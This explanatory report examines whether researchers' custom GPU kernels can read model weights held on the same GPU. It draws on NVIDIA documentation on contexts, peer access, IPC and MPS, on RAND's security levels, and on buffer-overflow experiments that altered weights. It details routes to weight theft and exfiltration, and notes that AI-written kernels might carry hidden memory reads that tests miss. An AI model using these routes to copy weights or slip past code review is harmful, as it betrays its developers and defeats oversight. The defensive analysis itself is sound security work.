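# Can custom GPU kernels written by researchers read model weights held in the same GPU's memory?

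## How research kernels and model weights come to share a GPU

AI companies train and run their models on graphics processing units (GPUs), processors that apply the same operation to many numbers at once. Standard libraries supply most of the code for the arithmetic, but researchers also write their own GPU functions, called kernels (unrelated to operating system kernels). A program on the machine's ordinary processor, the CPU, launches a kernel, which then runs on the GPU in many parallel threads. Researchers usually write custom kernels for speed, since a single one can do in one pass through memory what standard library code does in several.

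Researchers often run these kernels on GPUs that also hold a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. A kernel needs access to some of the GPU's memory to do its job. Whether it can also read the rest depends on whether the kernel and the model are separate programs and, if they are, on how the GPU separates one program's memory from another's.

### Weights in device memory

Training a model means adjusting its weights until the output is good enough. OpenAI, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for advanced AI*, describes the result as "sequences of numbers stored in a file or series of files". Those files hold the value of all the data, computing and research used to produce them. The US research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone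 who steals the weights avoids that cost. According to RAND, the thief then needs only the computing power to run the model, which is cheap by comparison, and the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights.

A developer can keep weights encrypted on disk and on the network, but not while the model computes. The GPU multiplies inputs by the weights, and its arithmetic units need the unencrypted values to do so. Schemes for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but they are far too slow for large models. The program therefore decrypts the files and copies the weights into device memory, the DRAM attached to the GPU, where they stay while the model is in service. The newsletter post *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* by elsiejang1 describes this as a general weakness of data in use, which is exposed in working memory however well its owner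 protects it elsewhere.

Systems designed for confidentiality still perform this step, but inside a protected boundary. The forum post *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* discusses designs in which the weights stay encrypted until they are inside the boundary, where software decrypts them. The boundary helps protect the weights from code outside it, but a research kernel that works on the weights has to run inside it.

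A model with 30 billion weights, at one byte per weight, makes a convenient example. It takes up 30 GB. NVIDIA, the company that makes most of the GPUs in AI data centres, lists 80 GB of memory for the SXM version of its H100 and a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second. The example model fits with room to spare, and a kernel with access to all of it could read it in

30 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s ≈ 0.009 seconds,

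or about 9 milliseconds. That is the peak rate, and a real kernel would take somewhat longer. Reading every weight is also nothing out of the ordinary. A dense model, meaning one that uses all of its weights on every input, needs a full pass over them for each step of text generation, so the GPU does this many times a second in normal service. One more pass would be hard to spot from its duration alone.

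### From source code to a running kernel

Most researchers write kernels either in CUDA C++, NVIDIA's extension of the C++ language, or in Triton, a Python-based language and compiler. NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* includes the full code for a standard teaching example, a kernel that adds two arrays of numbers. Its arguments are the addresses of the two input arrays, the address of an output array, and a count, n. Each thread computes its position in the arrays and, if that position is below n, loads one number from each input, adds them and stores the sum.

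The check against n is a line of code that the programmer chose to write. The addresses are 64-bit numbers with no length attached. The code still compiles if the programmer leaves out the check, passes the wrong count, or adds an unrelated number to an address.

NVIDIA's compiler first turns the GPU part of the source into PTX, an assembly language for an idealised NVIDIA GPU. A second program then turns the PTX into machine code for a particular generation of hardware. Triton also generates PTX, which is compiled the same way. In PTX, the addition kernel reads memory with the `ld.global` instruction, which takes an address from a register and fetches whatever is stored there, without specifying an array.

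The second stage can happen while the application is running. According to NVIDIA's *The CUDA platform*, the driver (the NVIDIA software that controls the GPU) can compile PTX at that point, and a separate library can produce PTX from CUDA source. This helps programs run on future GPUs, but it makes kernels harder to review before they run, because a program can generate or download a new kernel after a colleague has approved the program's source code.

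AI researchers usually add their own kernels to a model through PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. Zou's *Custom C++ and CUDA Operators* describes the recommended method, using the example of a kernel that multiplies two arrays and adds a constant. The researcher wraps the kernel in a C++ function that runs on the CPU. This function receives tensors, which are PyTorch's arrays, and checks that they are on the GPU and have matching sizes and the right number type. It then gets each tensor's raw memory address and launches the kernel with those addresses as arguments. The researcher also registers the operation under a name so that Python code can call it.

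All of those checks happen on the CPU before the launch. They protect an honest researcher from mistakes but do not confine the kernel once it is running. Registration does not confine it either. According to PyTorch, a programmer can pass a tensor's address to a kernel without registering anything; registration lets the kernel work with features such as automatic differentiation. Kernels also receive addresses in Triton, where the example in PyTorch's *Custom GPU Kernels via Triton* takes pointers to its input and output vectors, and in the newer extension interface shown in the conference slides *How to Write C++ Extensions in 2026* (2026).

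### From a virtual address to physical memory

A process is a running program together with the memory that the operating system has given it. Its counterpart on the GPU is the CUDA context, which NVIDIA's *The CUDA Driver API* calls "analogous to a CPU process". A context holds the program's allocations and loaded code. It also has its own address space, so the same address in two contexts refers to two different places in memory.

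The driver, which NVIDIA suggests thinking of as the GPU's operating system, maintains this separation. It allocates device memory and manages a page table for each context. The table maps the virtual addresses that programs use to physical locations in DRAM, in fixed-size blocks called pages.

To read one weight from a layer of the example model, a thread adds the weight's position, in bytes, to the layer's starting address, which the kernel received as an argument. The thread then issues a load instruction for the resulting virtual address. Unless a cache close to the thread already holds the value, the GPU's memory-management unit splits the address into a page number and an offset within that page. It looks up the page number in the context's page table, or in a small store of recent translations, to find the matching physical page, then adds the offset to get the physical address. The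 request goes to the GPU's large shared cache, which NVIDIA puts at 50 MB for the H100, and then to the DRAM if the cache does not hold the value. The GPU loads the weight into a register, where the thread can use it. If the page table has no valid entry for the page, the load fails and the program gets an error.

This lookup checks that the page is mapped in the context and that the context may access it in this way. It does not check whether the address lies inside an array the researcher meant to use, and an ordinary entry does not record which kernel, library or colleague the page is for. A load that strays from one array into another within the same context can therefore succeed if it lands on a mapped page.

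The page table is also a small target compared with what it protects. With 2 MB pages, a common size for large allocations, about 14,300 entries cover the 30 GB model.

### Three ways to share a GPU

In the simplest arrangement, the kernel and the weights are in the same process. A researcher loads the model in PyTorch, replaces one of its operations with a custom kernel and runs the result. Most kernel research on a model works this way, because the kernel has to take part in the model's computation. The process normally has one context per GPU and one page table, which must include the weights for the model to run. NVIDIA presents this sharing as a feature that lets modules written by independent third parties work together in one context.

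An organisation can instead put the weights in one process and the research kernel in another on the same GPU. An H100 with 80 GB of memory can hold the example model with plenty of room to spare. The two processes can take turns, or they can run at the same time through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS). Each has its own address space, so the address of a weight in the model's process maps to different memory in the researcher's process, or to none. The kernel can then read the weights directly only if this separation fails, for example through a driver flaw or a corrupted page table.

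The strongest way to separate workloads on a single GPU is to run each in its own Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) instance. MIG is NVIDIA's scheme for partitioning a GPU in hardware so that each instance has its own compute units, cache and memory. NVIDIA lists up to seven instances of 10 GB each for the H100 SXM. The example model would not fit in 10 GB, so its owner would have to split the GPU into fewer, larger instances.

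Organisations share GPUs partly to save money. A GPU that serves a model at night may be free for experiments during the day, and buying a second card for every researcher is expensive. Keeping kernels and weights separate also limits the research, because a kernel must be able to read the weights to speed up the layers that use them.

### Who might misuse a kernel

A researcher might try to steal the weights, or an outsider might take over an honest researcher's account and submit kernels under that name. Nothing on the GPU distinguishes the outsider's kernels from the researcher's.

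Hostile code can also arrive in a dependency. Hugging Face's *From Zero to GPU* (2025) describes a tool that lets a researcher download a compiled kernel from a public repository and load it into a running Python program with one function call. Researchers can pin a kernel to an exact revision or lock the versions for a whole project. If they ask for a range of versions instead, the tool fetches the latest release that fits, which could be a poisoned update. Such a package contains CPU code as well as GPU code. Zou explains that parts of a PyTorch extension run as soon as Python loads it, so a malicious extension could act before anyone calls its kernel. Inside the model's own process, it could copy the weights out of device memory with standard library calls and would not need a special kernel.

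AI systems also write kernels, and a researcher may test one for speed and correct output without reading every line. Those tests might not reveal an extra memory read, whether accidental or deliberate.

After a kernel reads the weights, they still have to be moved out of the organisation. A kernel normally writes its results to another part of device memory. CPU code has to copy them off the GPU, and they then have to leave over the network or on a physical device. NVIDIA lists 128 GB/s for the H100's PCIe connection to the rest of the machine. At that rate, copying 30 GB takes about a quarter of a second, or half a second if the figure counts traffic in both directions, as such figures usually do. Sending it over a network link of one gigabit per second would take four minutes. If the operator capped outgoing traffic at one megabyte per second, it would take more than eight hours.

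RAND puts the size of frontier models in the terabytes and counts it as an advantage for the defender, because large transfers are easier to notice and block. The advantage is smaller for the example model, which would fit on a cheap USB stick. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about capping the output of systems that hold weights. Some thought a cap would be extremely useful and would hinder legitimate work little, while others called it ineffective and harmful.

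### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report did much to recast the theft of weights as a problem of system design. From published evidence and interviews with about 30 experts, RAND listed 38 ways to attack weights, including bribery, side channels and deliberate compromise of machine-learning software. The experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk, and RAND assumed that the most capable states know of many software flaws that defenders have not yet found. Both points weaken the usual defences. A list of authorised users does not stop a thief who is on it, and prompt updates do not fix a flaw that only the attacker has found. The remaining defence is to build systems that let even authorised people and code do only a few things with the weights. RAND arranged its proposals in five security levels, each including the measures of the levels below it.

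| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of measures for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls and access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Monitoring of every copy; encryption in transit |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Access only through software that makes copying harder |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing; hardware limits on output rate |
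| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; advanced defences against side channels |

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, and the later SL5 Standard sets out rules for systems that aim at it. Custom kernels already pose a difficulty at SL3, which calls for any code that accesses the weights to provide only simple forms of access and to use as little outside code as possible. A kernel in the model's own process gives very flexible access, and researchers change their kernels constantly.

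RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. Some wanted to cut the number to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND argued that narrower interfaces would ease the conflict, since more people can safely use a system that gives each of them less access. Such an interface works well for a researcher who only needs to send prompts to a model, but it is much harder to arrange for one who rewrites the code that multiplies by the weights.

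## What NVIDIA's documentation promises about contexts and shared addresses

An interface that gives a researcher access to only part of what a model's process can reach needs a boundary somewhere on the machine to enforce that limit. NVIDIA describes the boundaries its software provides in a programming guide, a driver reference and a manual for MPS. These documents are evidence of how NVIDIA intends the system to behave, but they don't report attack tests. NVIDIA wrote most of them to help programmers get good performance, so they often mention isolation only in passing.

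The documented ways to read memory almost certainly work, because ordinary programs depend on them. The documented limits are less certain to hold, because a flaw in the driver or the hardware could break one without disturbing any ordinary program.

### Contexts and pointers

A CUDA device pointer is an integer that programmers can convert to an ordinary C++ pointer and back. The integer does not identify the process it came from. If a researcher copies the address of the model's first layer into a kernel in a second process, the GPU looks it up in the second process's page table, which does not map it to the layer.

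NVIDIA's *Interprocess Communication* states that device pointers "are not valid outside the process that created them", so knowing an address from another process is not enough to read that process's memory. Within a process, any thread can use a device pointer that another thread created.

A custom kernel usually runs in the model's context by default. Most programs use the CUDA runtime, a layer above the driver interface, and the runtime creates a "primary context" for them. If a program has already created a context through the driver, later runtime calls use that one. NVIDIA expects most libraries to work in the context the application provides, and the driver counts how many libraries are using it so that none destroys it too early.

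A process can also hold several contexts, so a programmer could load the weights in one and run research kernels in another, which would give the kernels a separate address space. This might prevent a buggy kernel from reading the weights by accident, but it would not confine the CPU code that comes with the kernels. A CPU thread can switch between contexts, and the driver has a documented call for obtaining the primary context. A malicious extension could therefore switch to the model's context and launch its kernel there.

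When a program destroys a context, the system automatically "cleans up" the resources the context held. NVIDIA promises here to release the memory but not to erase it.

### One range of addresses per process

CUDA has supported unified virtual addressing (UVA) since version 4. NVIDIA's *Unified and System Memory* defines UVA as a single virtual address space for all CPU memory and all GPU memory "within a single OS process". The CPU and each GPU have their own part of that space. According to NVIDIA's *Unified Addressing*, UVA is on automatically in 64-bit processes, so practically all current AI software uses it.

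In a made-up example, a process on a machine with two GPUs might use addresses 0 to 999 for the CPU, 1,000 to 1,999 for GPU 0, and 2,000 to 2,999 for GPU 1.

1. The program allocates space for a layer on GPU 0, and the driver returns the address 1,200.
2. Later the program asks the driver to copy the layer from address 1,200 to address 300. It does not specify the kind of memory at either end.
3. The driver infers both locations from the numbers: 1,200 is on GPU 0 and 300 is in CPU memory.
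4. The driver copies the data from the GPU to the CPU.

With unified virtual addressing (UVA), the programmer doesn't have to choose a different copy function for each direction of transfer. The program can also query the driver for the kind of memory any pointer refers to and which GPU holds it.

A second process has its own address range, even if it also uses GPU 0. UVA unifies addresses across the CPU and GPUs within one process, but not between processes.

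UVA also does not protect memory within a process, because it assigns addresses without recording who may use them. NVIDIA's documentation describes both a separate address space for each context and a single address space for the whole process. These descriptions are compatible if UVA determines what each address refers to throughout the process, while each context's page table determines which addresses its kernels can use. The rules for peer access, covered below, support this reading, since a context cannot use another GPU's memory until the program enables it. When the weights and the kernel are in the same context, the same addresses and page table apply to both.

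Programs often speed up copies to the GPU by pinning a region of CPU memory, which stops the operating system from moving it or swapping it to disk. NVIDIA states that pinned memory from the driver's standard allocation calls is always directly accessible from all contexts on all GPUs that support unified addressing. If a program places weights in this memory on their way to the GPU, kernels in every context in the process can read that copy until the program overwrites or frees it.

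### Managed memory and ordinary CPU memory

UVA gives every piece of memory a distinct address but does not move data. Managed memory, which NVIDIA also calls unified memory, adds automatic data movement. A program allocates a managed array once, and both CPU code and kernels can use it. On most Linux systems, the driver usually places each part of the array near the processor that first accesses it and moves it when another processor accesses it. The program can allocate more managed memory than the GPU physically has.

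Moving idle weights from the GPU to CPU memory before running a research kernel in the same process does not protect them if they are in managed memory. When the kernel reads their address, the system either moves them back to the GPU or lets the kernel read them across the link between the GPU and CPU.

On some machines the same is true of CPU memory that no one allocated for GPU use. NVIDIA's Grace Hopper and Grace Blackwell systems connect an NVIDIA CPU to the GPU over the fast NVLink-C2C link. The GPU can then use the process's CPU page tables through a hardware feature called Address Translation Services (ATS). For GPUs on an ordinary PCIe connection, a Linux feature called Heterogeneous Memory Management (HMM) gives a similar result in software. It may be available on Linux 6.1.24, 6.2.11, or 6.3 and later. NVIDIA's *Unified Memory* classifies both kinds of system as having full unified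 memory support.

On a system with either feature, all of the process's CPU memory is managed memory, however the program allocated it. If the program maps a weight file into memory, a kernel can therefore read the weights even if no copy of them is on the GPU. A kernel could also read a decryption key or a network password that the process keeps in ordinary memory. The key may be worth more to a thief than the weights on the GPU if it decrypts other stored versions of the model.

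The access is not symmetrical. CPU code on a Grace Hopper machine cannot directly read an array that the program allocated for the GPU alone with the standard `cudaMalloc` call. It can still copy the array through the driver, so the restriction does not protect weights from hostile CPU code.

Without ATS or HMM, a kernel is not guaranteed access to ordinary CPU memory, but CPU code can make an existing region available with a call that pins it and maps it for the GPU. NVIDIA presents this call as useful for memory allocated by third-party libraries or other code the developer does not control. The call requires no action by the code that allocated the memory.

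These features let a kernel reach more memory inside its own process. According to NVIDIA's documentation, they do not give it access to the CPU memory of other processes. An operator who relies on process separation therefore has to check what else is in the research process, including any weights an earlier step left in its CPU memory.

### Peer access between GPUs

Large models often need several GPUs, and a process can use peer access to let kernels on one GPU read another GPU's memory directly. According to NVIDIA's *Peer Context Memory Access*, the program enables this with a call from the context that will read the memory, naming the context that holds it. Both GPUs must support unified addressing and belong to the same major hardware generation, and the machine must allow a direct connection between them.

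If the call succeeds, all of the named context's allocations immediately become accessible at the same addresses as before. The call grants access in only one direction, so reading in the other direction requires a second call. The procedure requires no separate approval step in the context that owns the memory. Both contexts belong to the calling process, and NVIDIA lets that process enable the access.

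If an organisation puts the example 30 GB model on GPU 0 and a research kernel on GPU 1 but runs both from one process, the kernel cannot initially read the weights. CPU code anywhere in the process can give it access by enabling peer access with one call. If the model spans several GPUs, the code that runs it may have already enabled peer access for its own use.

The common runtime version of the call, `cudaEnablePeerAccess`, also makes the driver open every existing and future `cudaMalloc` allocation on the chosen GPU. NVIDIA's *Virtual Memory Management* warns programmers only about the time this spends on unnecessary mappings. A program that enables peer access to exchange intermediate results will open the weights too if it allocated them with `cudaMalloc`.

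### Handles between processes

Two processes can deliberately share device memory through CUDA interprocess communication (CUDA IPC). The process that owns an allocation gets a handle from the driver, which is a token that another process can use to open the allocation. It sends the handle to the other process through the operating system, for example in a file or in shared CPU memory. The receiving process passes the handle to the driver and gets back a pointer that is valid in its own address space. Its kernels can then read and write the memory through that pointer.

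CPU code in the owning process must create the handle and send it. A kernel in the research process cannot obtain the handle by guessing an address. The feature works only on Linux and does not work for managed allocations.

An organisation that keeps the weights and the research code in separate processes might use CUDA IPC to pass intermediate results between them without a slow copy. This can share more memory than the owner intended, because `cudaMalloc` may place a small allocation inside a larger block for speed, and CUDA IPC then shares the entire block. NVIDIA acknowledges that this can "potentially lead to information disclosure between processes" and recommends sharing only allocations whose size is a multiple of 2 MiB.

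Suppose the driver places a 0.5 MiB array of results in a 2 MiB block and uses the rest for part of a small layer. A handle to the results would also expose the other 1.5 MiB, or about 1.6 million weights at one byte each. That is a tiny share of a model with 30 billion weights, but this leak requires no flaw in the driver and no hostile code in the model's process. A framework that takes large blocks from CUDA and divides them among its own arrays could expose far more, because a handle covers the whole CUDA block.

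### Access rights by device

CUDA 10.2 added more precise memory-mapping calls, which split an allocation into four steps. According to NVIDIA's *Introducing Low-Level GPU Virtual Memory Management*, the program creates a piece of physical memory and receives a handle to it, reserves a range of virtual addresses, maps the memory to that range, and then sets which devices may use it.

Until the last step, no GPU can read the memory, even though the mapping exists. A kernel that tries to read it causes a fault, as it would with an invalid address. NVIDIA chose this default to avoid the overhead of mapping every allocation to every GPU, but it also lets the program block access to memory.

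The permission in the last step applies to a whole device, such as GPU 0, and has no field for a particular kernel, library or researcher. In an early forum discussion of NVIDIA's *Introducing Low-Level GPU Virtual Memory Management*, an NVIDIA employee said the company had defined a read-only permission but not yet implemented it. The current MPS manual treats read-only access as an available setting. Read-only access could stop a kernel from altering the weights but not from copying them.

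A program could use these calls to temporarily hide the weights from a GPU. It would wait for the model to finish its current work, unmap the weights, run the research kernel on other data, wait for that kernel to finish, and map the weights again. The driver keeps the physical memory allocated as long as the program keeps its handle. While the kernel runs, the weights are still in DRAM but have no virtual address in the context, so the kernel cannot read them.

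The kernel cannot reverse this by itself. The staff member explained in the same thread that mapping requires system calls on the CPU, and that letting a kernel do it without the CPU would be difficult. The researcher's CPU code, however, runs in the same process and can make those calls if it finds the handle, which the program has to store somewhere in its own memory.

NVIDIA warns programmers not to assume that earlier GPU work has finished when a call to unmap memory or change its access returns. If the program maps the weights again while the research kernel is still running, the kernel may be able to read them. The program must also record every address where it maps the weights, since it can map the same memory at several addresses.

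A program can unmap weights to hide them from a kernel only if the kernel does not need them. Kernels running at the same time in one context share a page table and have the same access rights, so a researcher's kernel can read any layer that the model's own kernel can read. A kernel that speeds up a layer needs that layer mapped, and therefore readable, while it runs. The program could in principle unmap the other layers, but constantly mapping and unmapping them would take time.

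### Sharing mapped memory across processes

A program can also use the memory-mapping calls to share memory with another process. When it creates the allocation, it must request a type of handle that other processes can use, then export the handle and send it. The receiving process imports the handle, maps the memory into its own address space and sets the access rights for its GPU. NVIDIA leaves the delivery method to the developer, who must make sure that only the intended process receives the handle.

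The owner picks each allocation separately, so it can share a buffer of results without the weights. This is safer than how CUDA IPC treats small `cudaMalloc` arrays. In both systems, the owning process first decides whether to share memory.

"Fabric" handles work between machines in a cluster whose GPUs are connected by a fast network. They require access to an IMEX channel, a device file through which the driver controls sharing. System administrators normally create these files, although the driver can create the first one. An import fails if the two processes do not have access to the same channel.

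NVIDIA's reference entry for these calls, also called *Virtual Memory Management*, explains that the channels separate users from each other but not one user's processes. All processes under one user account can share memory if the account has a valid channel. An organisation that runs every research job and every model under one service account therefore gets no separation from this check. The owning process would still have to export the memory, but the channel check would not stop it from sharing with the wrong job.

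### Multi-Process Service

Processes that share a GPU through MPS are called clients. Their kernels can overlap, so small jobs do not leave much of the GPU idle.

Before the Volta generation of GPUs (2017), all MPS clients shared one GPU address space, so putting the model and the research kernel in separate processes did not give them separate GPU addresses. Since Volta, each client has had its own GPU address space, which NVIDIA's *Introduction* to MPS lists as an improvement. NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* now describes these as "fully isolated GPU address spaces". This applies to the H100, which is two generations newer than Volta.

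The isolation covers addresses, but kernels from different clients can still run on the same compute unit. Administrators can give clients separate groups of compute units on newer GPUs and can cap how much memory each client allocates, but neither setting changes which addresses a client can read.

If one client's kernel causes a fatal fault, for instance by reading an unmapped address, MPS reports the fault to every client on the affected GPU, and all of them have to exit before the server accepts new ones. A bug in a research kernel can therefore shut down a model running on the same GPU. The server logs which process caused a fatal memory fault, so an attacker who probed random addresses would soon attract attention. Ordinary monitoring tools such as `nvidia-smi` are less informative because they attribute all clients' activity to the MPS server.

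By default, an MPS server accepts clients from only one Linux user at a time. In an example from NVIDIA's *Architecture*, if Bob starts a program while Alice's clients are running, the program has to wait until they exit, and MPS then starts a new server for him. This prevents different users' programs from running under MPS at the same time, but it does not separate a model and a research job that run under the same account.

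An administrator can remove the restriction by turning on multi-user mode. The server then runs as root, the Linux account with full control of the machine, and clients from all users appear as clients of root. Users share log files, and a fault in one user's program can stop another user's job. NVIDIA describes the mode as "dropping isolation between users" and tells administrators to make sure first that this isolation "can be safely disregarded".

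NVIDIA does not specify whether the loss of isolation it warns about includes GPU memory, and it says that clients have isolated address spaces without making an exception for multi-user mode. The page tables may stay separate, with only the checks based on user identity removed. An operator with valuable weights has little reason to rely on that possibility, since NVIDIA recommends multi-user mode only where separation between users does not matter.

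### MLOPart and locality domains

On some GPUs of the Blackwell generation and later, MPS can present one physical GPU as several smaller devices. NVIDIA first called this feature MLOPart and now calls the devices locality domains. Each device pairs compute units with nearby memory to reduce delays. In the manual's example, a B300 with 128 compute units becomes two devices with 64 each.

Locality domains on the same GPU share its memory and can address each other's memory directly, without the call that peer access normally requires. A locality domain is therefore not a secure partition, though it may look like one from within a program because it has its own name and identifier and reports its own free memory.

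When the domains use memory on another device, their access rights also merge, so the most permissive setting for any of them applies to all. If a program gives one domain read-only access to an array and gives the other none, both can read it. Denying a research kernel's domain access to the weights would therefore not hide them from the kernel if the other domain had access.

NVIDIA describes these rules in terms of devices. They clearly apply within one process, but NVIDIA does not say whether they apply across processes. MPS clients have isolated address spaces, so two processes on neighbouring domains should not be able to read each other's arrays, but this is an inference from two separate parts of the manual. Locality domains do not work on MIG instances, which are NVIDIA's actual hardware partitions.

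### Documented boundaries and who can open them

The table summarizes NVIDIA's documentation on each mechanism. "CPU code" means any code running on the CPU in the relevant process, including a researcher's extension or a downloaded package.

| Mechanism | Documented boundary | Who can open it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | A separate address space for each context | CPU code, by switching to the other context |
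| UVA | One range of addresses per process | No one; UVA only numbers memory |
| Pinned CPU memory | The process | Already open to all its contexts |
| Managed memory | The process | Already open to its CPU code and kernels |
| Ordinary CPU memory with ATS or HMM | The process | Already open to its kernels |
| Ordinary CPU memory without ATS or HMM | Memory not mapped for the GPU | CPU code, by registering a region |
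| Peer access | Each GPU's memory within a process | CPU code in the reading context; the owning context is not asked |
| CUDA IPC | The process | CPU code in the owning process, by creating and sending a handle |
| Memory-mapping calls in one process | A device's access to a range of addresses | CPU code |
| Memory-mapping handles between processes | The process | CPU code in the owning process; the receiver then sets its own access |
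| Fabric handles | The process and the IMEX channel | CPU code in the owning process, if the administrator has given both sides the same channel |
| MPS before Volta | None between clients' GPU addresses | Already open |
| MPS on Volta and later | A separate address space for each client | CPU code in the owning client, through a deliberate sharing call |
| MPS multi-user mode | Separate client addresses, but no isolation between users | An administrator with root access |
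| MLOPart or locality domains | None between domains on one GPU; effect across processes unspecified | Whoever starts the MPS server with the option on |

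## Experiments with kernels in the same process as the weights

NVIDIA's documentation describes no boundary between a kernel and the other data in its own context. Most tests of this on real GPUs were designed to answer other questions. Security researchers were studying how much damage a programming error could do, and benchmark designers were checking whether AI-written kernels were as fast as they seemed. Both groups found kernels using memory they were not intended to use.

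The most detailed tests are in *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit* (Guo, Zhang and Yang, 2024), which studied buffer overflows. In a buffer overflow, a program runs past the end of an array and reads or writes whatever lies beyond it. Three earlier studies, from 2016 and 2021, had found such errors on NVIDIA cards but concluded that the usual ways of using an overflow to take control of a program would not work on a GPU. Those studies used cards older than the Volta generation, which introduced a new instruction set.

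### Recovering the page table

Guo and colleagues took most of their measurements on a GeForce RTX 3080, a desktop card, with NVIDIA driver 470.63.01 and CUDA 11.4. They built a tool that copies the GPU's memory through direct memory access, a hardware path that bypasses the running program. They used the page table format shown in NVIDIA's published driver source code to find the table in the copied data and rebuild it. To simplify the work, they switched off address randomisation, a defence that puts a program's data and code at different addresses on each run.

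They could then pause a small kernel, search the copied memory for the numbers it had just written, and compare each array's physical location with the address the kernel used.

Each context has one page table, and every thread of every kernel in the program can use a buffer in global memory until the program frees it. Global memory is the part of device memory that a program allocates from the CPU, so it is where PyTorch puts a model's weights. Guo and colleagues give the facts about page tables and buffers as background, not as their own discoveries, but their results agree with both.

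### How far a stray access reaches

CUDA programs mainly use global, local and shared memory. Global and local memory are both in the card's DRAM, and each thread has its own local memory for its variables. Each block of threads has a small shared memory on the chip. The GPU has separate load and store instructions for each kind of memory, plus generic instructions that work on all three.

Guo and colleagues tested what an out-of-bounds access could reach with each type of instruction.

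| Instruction | Global memory | Local memory | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| For global memory only | Anywhere in the program | Any thread of the same kernel | None |
| For local memory only | None | The thread's own | None |
| For shared memory only | None | None | The thread's own block |
| Generic | Anywhere in the program | Any thread of the same kernel | The thread's own block |

The weights are in the first column. Practically every kernel reads its inputs from global memory, and the instruction it uses to do so can also reach every other global array in the program.

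The local-memory results were more surprising, because CUDA treats local memory as private to each thread. When 32 threads each printed the address of their own private array, the addresses were all the same, yet each thread found its own data there. The hardware apparently uses the thread's number when it translates such an address. But the page table also held a second, ordinary address for each piece of that data, and any thread that used the second address got the same value. Local memory therefore stays private between threads only if a kernel doesn't use those second addresses.

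An overflow in a local array can also lead to global memory access, though less directly. The compiler preferred local-only instructions for local arrays, and these cannot reach global memory. But in some functions the compiler also keeps the return address in local memory. This is the place in the code where the GPU continues when the function ends. Guo and colleagues overwrote it to make the GPU continue at code that could use any instruction.

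### Missing page permissions

On a CPU, the operating system can mark a page of memory as data, which stops the processor from running its contents as code. Guo and colleagues found that the GPU's page table format has no executable bit for this purpose, and in their tests the GPU ran the contents of data arrays as instructions. An attacker who can redirect a kernel's execution can therefore supply new code as part of the input.

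The page table format has a read-only bit, but the driver left it unset on every page the researchers examined, including the pages that held code. When they set the bit themselves while a program was running, the card blocked changes to the page. NVIDIA could therefore protect code pages on these cards with a driver update, while adding an executable bit would require a change to the format.

Neither bit would keep the weights secret, because the model's own kernels must be able to read them. Setting the read-only bit on the weights' pages would prevent only the sabotage described next.

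### Altered weights and accuracy

To measure the effect on a real application, Guo and colleagues moved to an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre card, inside a virtual machine with NVIDIA's virtual GPU software. They ran four image-recognition models in common frameworks such as PyTorch. They assumed the attacker was a remote user who knew how the weights were laid out in memory but could only send images to the model, not submit code.

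The attack needed a bug, and the researchers had not found a suitable one in the frameworks, so they added one. Their matrix multiplication function copied part of the input into a fixed-size local array without checking that it fitted. An oversized image then overflowed the array, and the weights stayed altered for everyone who used the model afterwards.

They changed weights only in each model's first layer, using two methods. With injected code, they could write any value and chose a large one. With code that the driver had already loaded into GPU memory, they could choose which weights to overwrite but not the new value. The table gives the models' accuracy in per cent.

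| Model and test images | Before | Chosen value, 10% of layer | Chosen value, whole layer | Uncontrolled value, 10% of layer | Uncontrolled value, whole layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 87.37 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 87.14 | 10.83 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 83.56 | 13.46 | 9.66 | 74.90 | 10.00 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 84.97 | 58.21 | 44.35 | 84.93 | 65.33 |
| Vision Transformer, ImageNet | 93.64 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 92.78 | 88.54 |

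CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so random guessing gets about 10% right. Writing chosen values to a tenth of one layer reduced ResNet-18 to guessing and ruined the Vision Transformer's accuracy. Guo and colleagues say the uncontrolled writes left accuracy largely unaffected because the value written happened to be small, like most weights. That is fair for the smaller changes, but two of the four models fell to roughly chance when the whole layer changed.

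The experiments also covered three small language models from the Flan-T5 family. Writing chosen values again reduced the models' accuracy to the level of random guessing. Uncontrolled writes to the whole layer lowered the largest model's score on a multiple-choice test from 42.0% to 35.0%.

These experiments altered weights but did not copy them. Loads and stores use the same address translation, so the injected code could presumably have read the weights too. A remote user would still have needed a way to retrieve them, such as through the model's answers, and Guo and colleagues did not test one.

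A researcher who writes a kernel is in a much stronger position than this remote user, because the researcher's job includes choosing the instructions the GPU runs. The remote user has to exploit a bug blindly to get the GPU to run a few instructions of their choosing.

Guo and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Erb, Collins and Greathouse that found 13 buffer overflows in seven of the 175 GPU programs it examined. No one in that literature had yet shown an exploitable buffer overflow in a major machine-learning framework.

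### Newer cards and drivers

Because results may differ between GPU generations and drivers, Guo and colleagues also ran their main tests on a V100, an RTX 2070, an A100 and an RTX 4090. Together with the RTX 3080, these cards cover four generations, from Volta to Ada Lovelace. The drivers were released between July 2021 and March 2024, and the weaknesses appeared on every card with every driver.

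The list includes no H100 or Blackwell cards, which large AI developers are more likely to use now. NVIDIA has known about the findings since October 2023 and may have changed some of the details. A newer system could differ in which addresses belong to local memory, whether the driver sets the read-only bit, and where the driver loads its own library code. Guo and colleagues also warn that they reverse-engineered the address handling and cannot be certain that every part of their account is right.

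Access to global memory is much less likely to have changed. Ordinary programs rely on it whenever one kernel uses an array that an earlier kernel filled, and NVIDIA still documents that kernels share this memory. A GPU that restricted each kernel to the arrays passed as its arguments would need some new way to identify those arrays, because a CUDA kernel receives only their starting addresses.

### Two tensors side by side

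PyTorch's allocator takes larger pieces of device memory, called segments, and divides them among tensors instead of requesting new memory from CUDA each time a program creates a tensor. This makes it easy for a small addressing error to reach real data.

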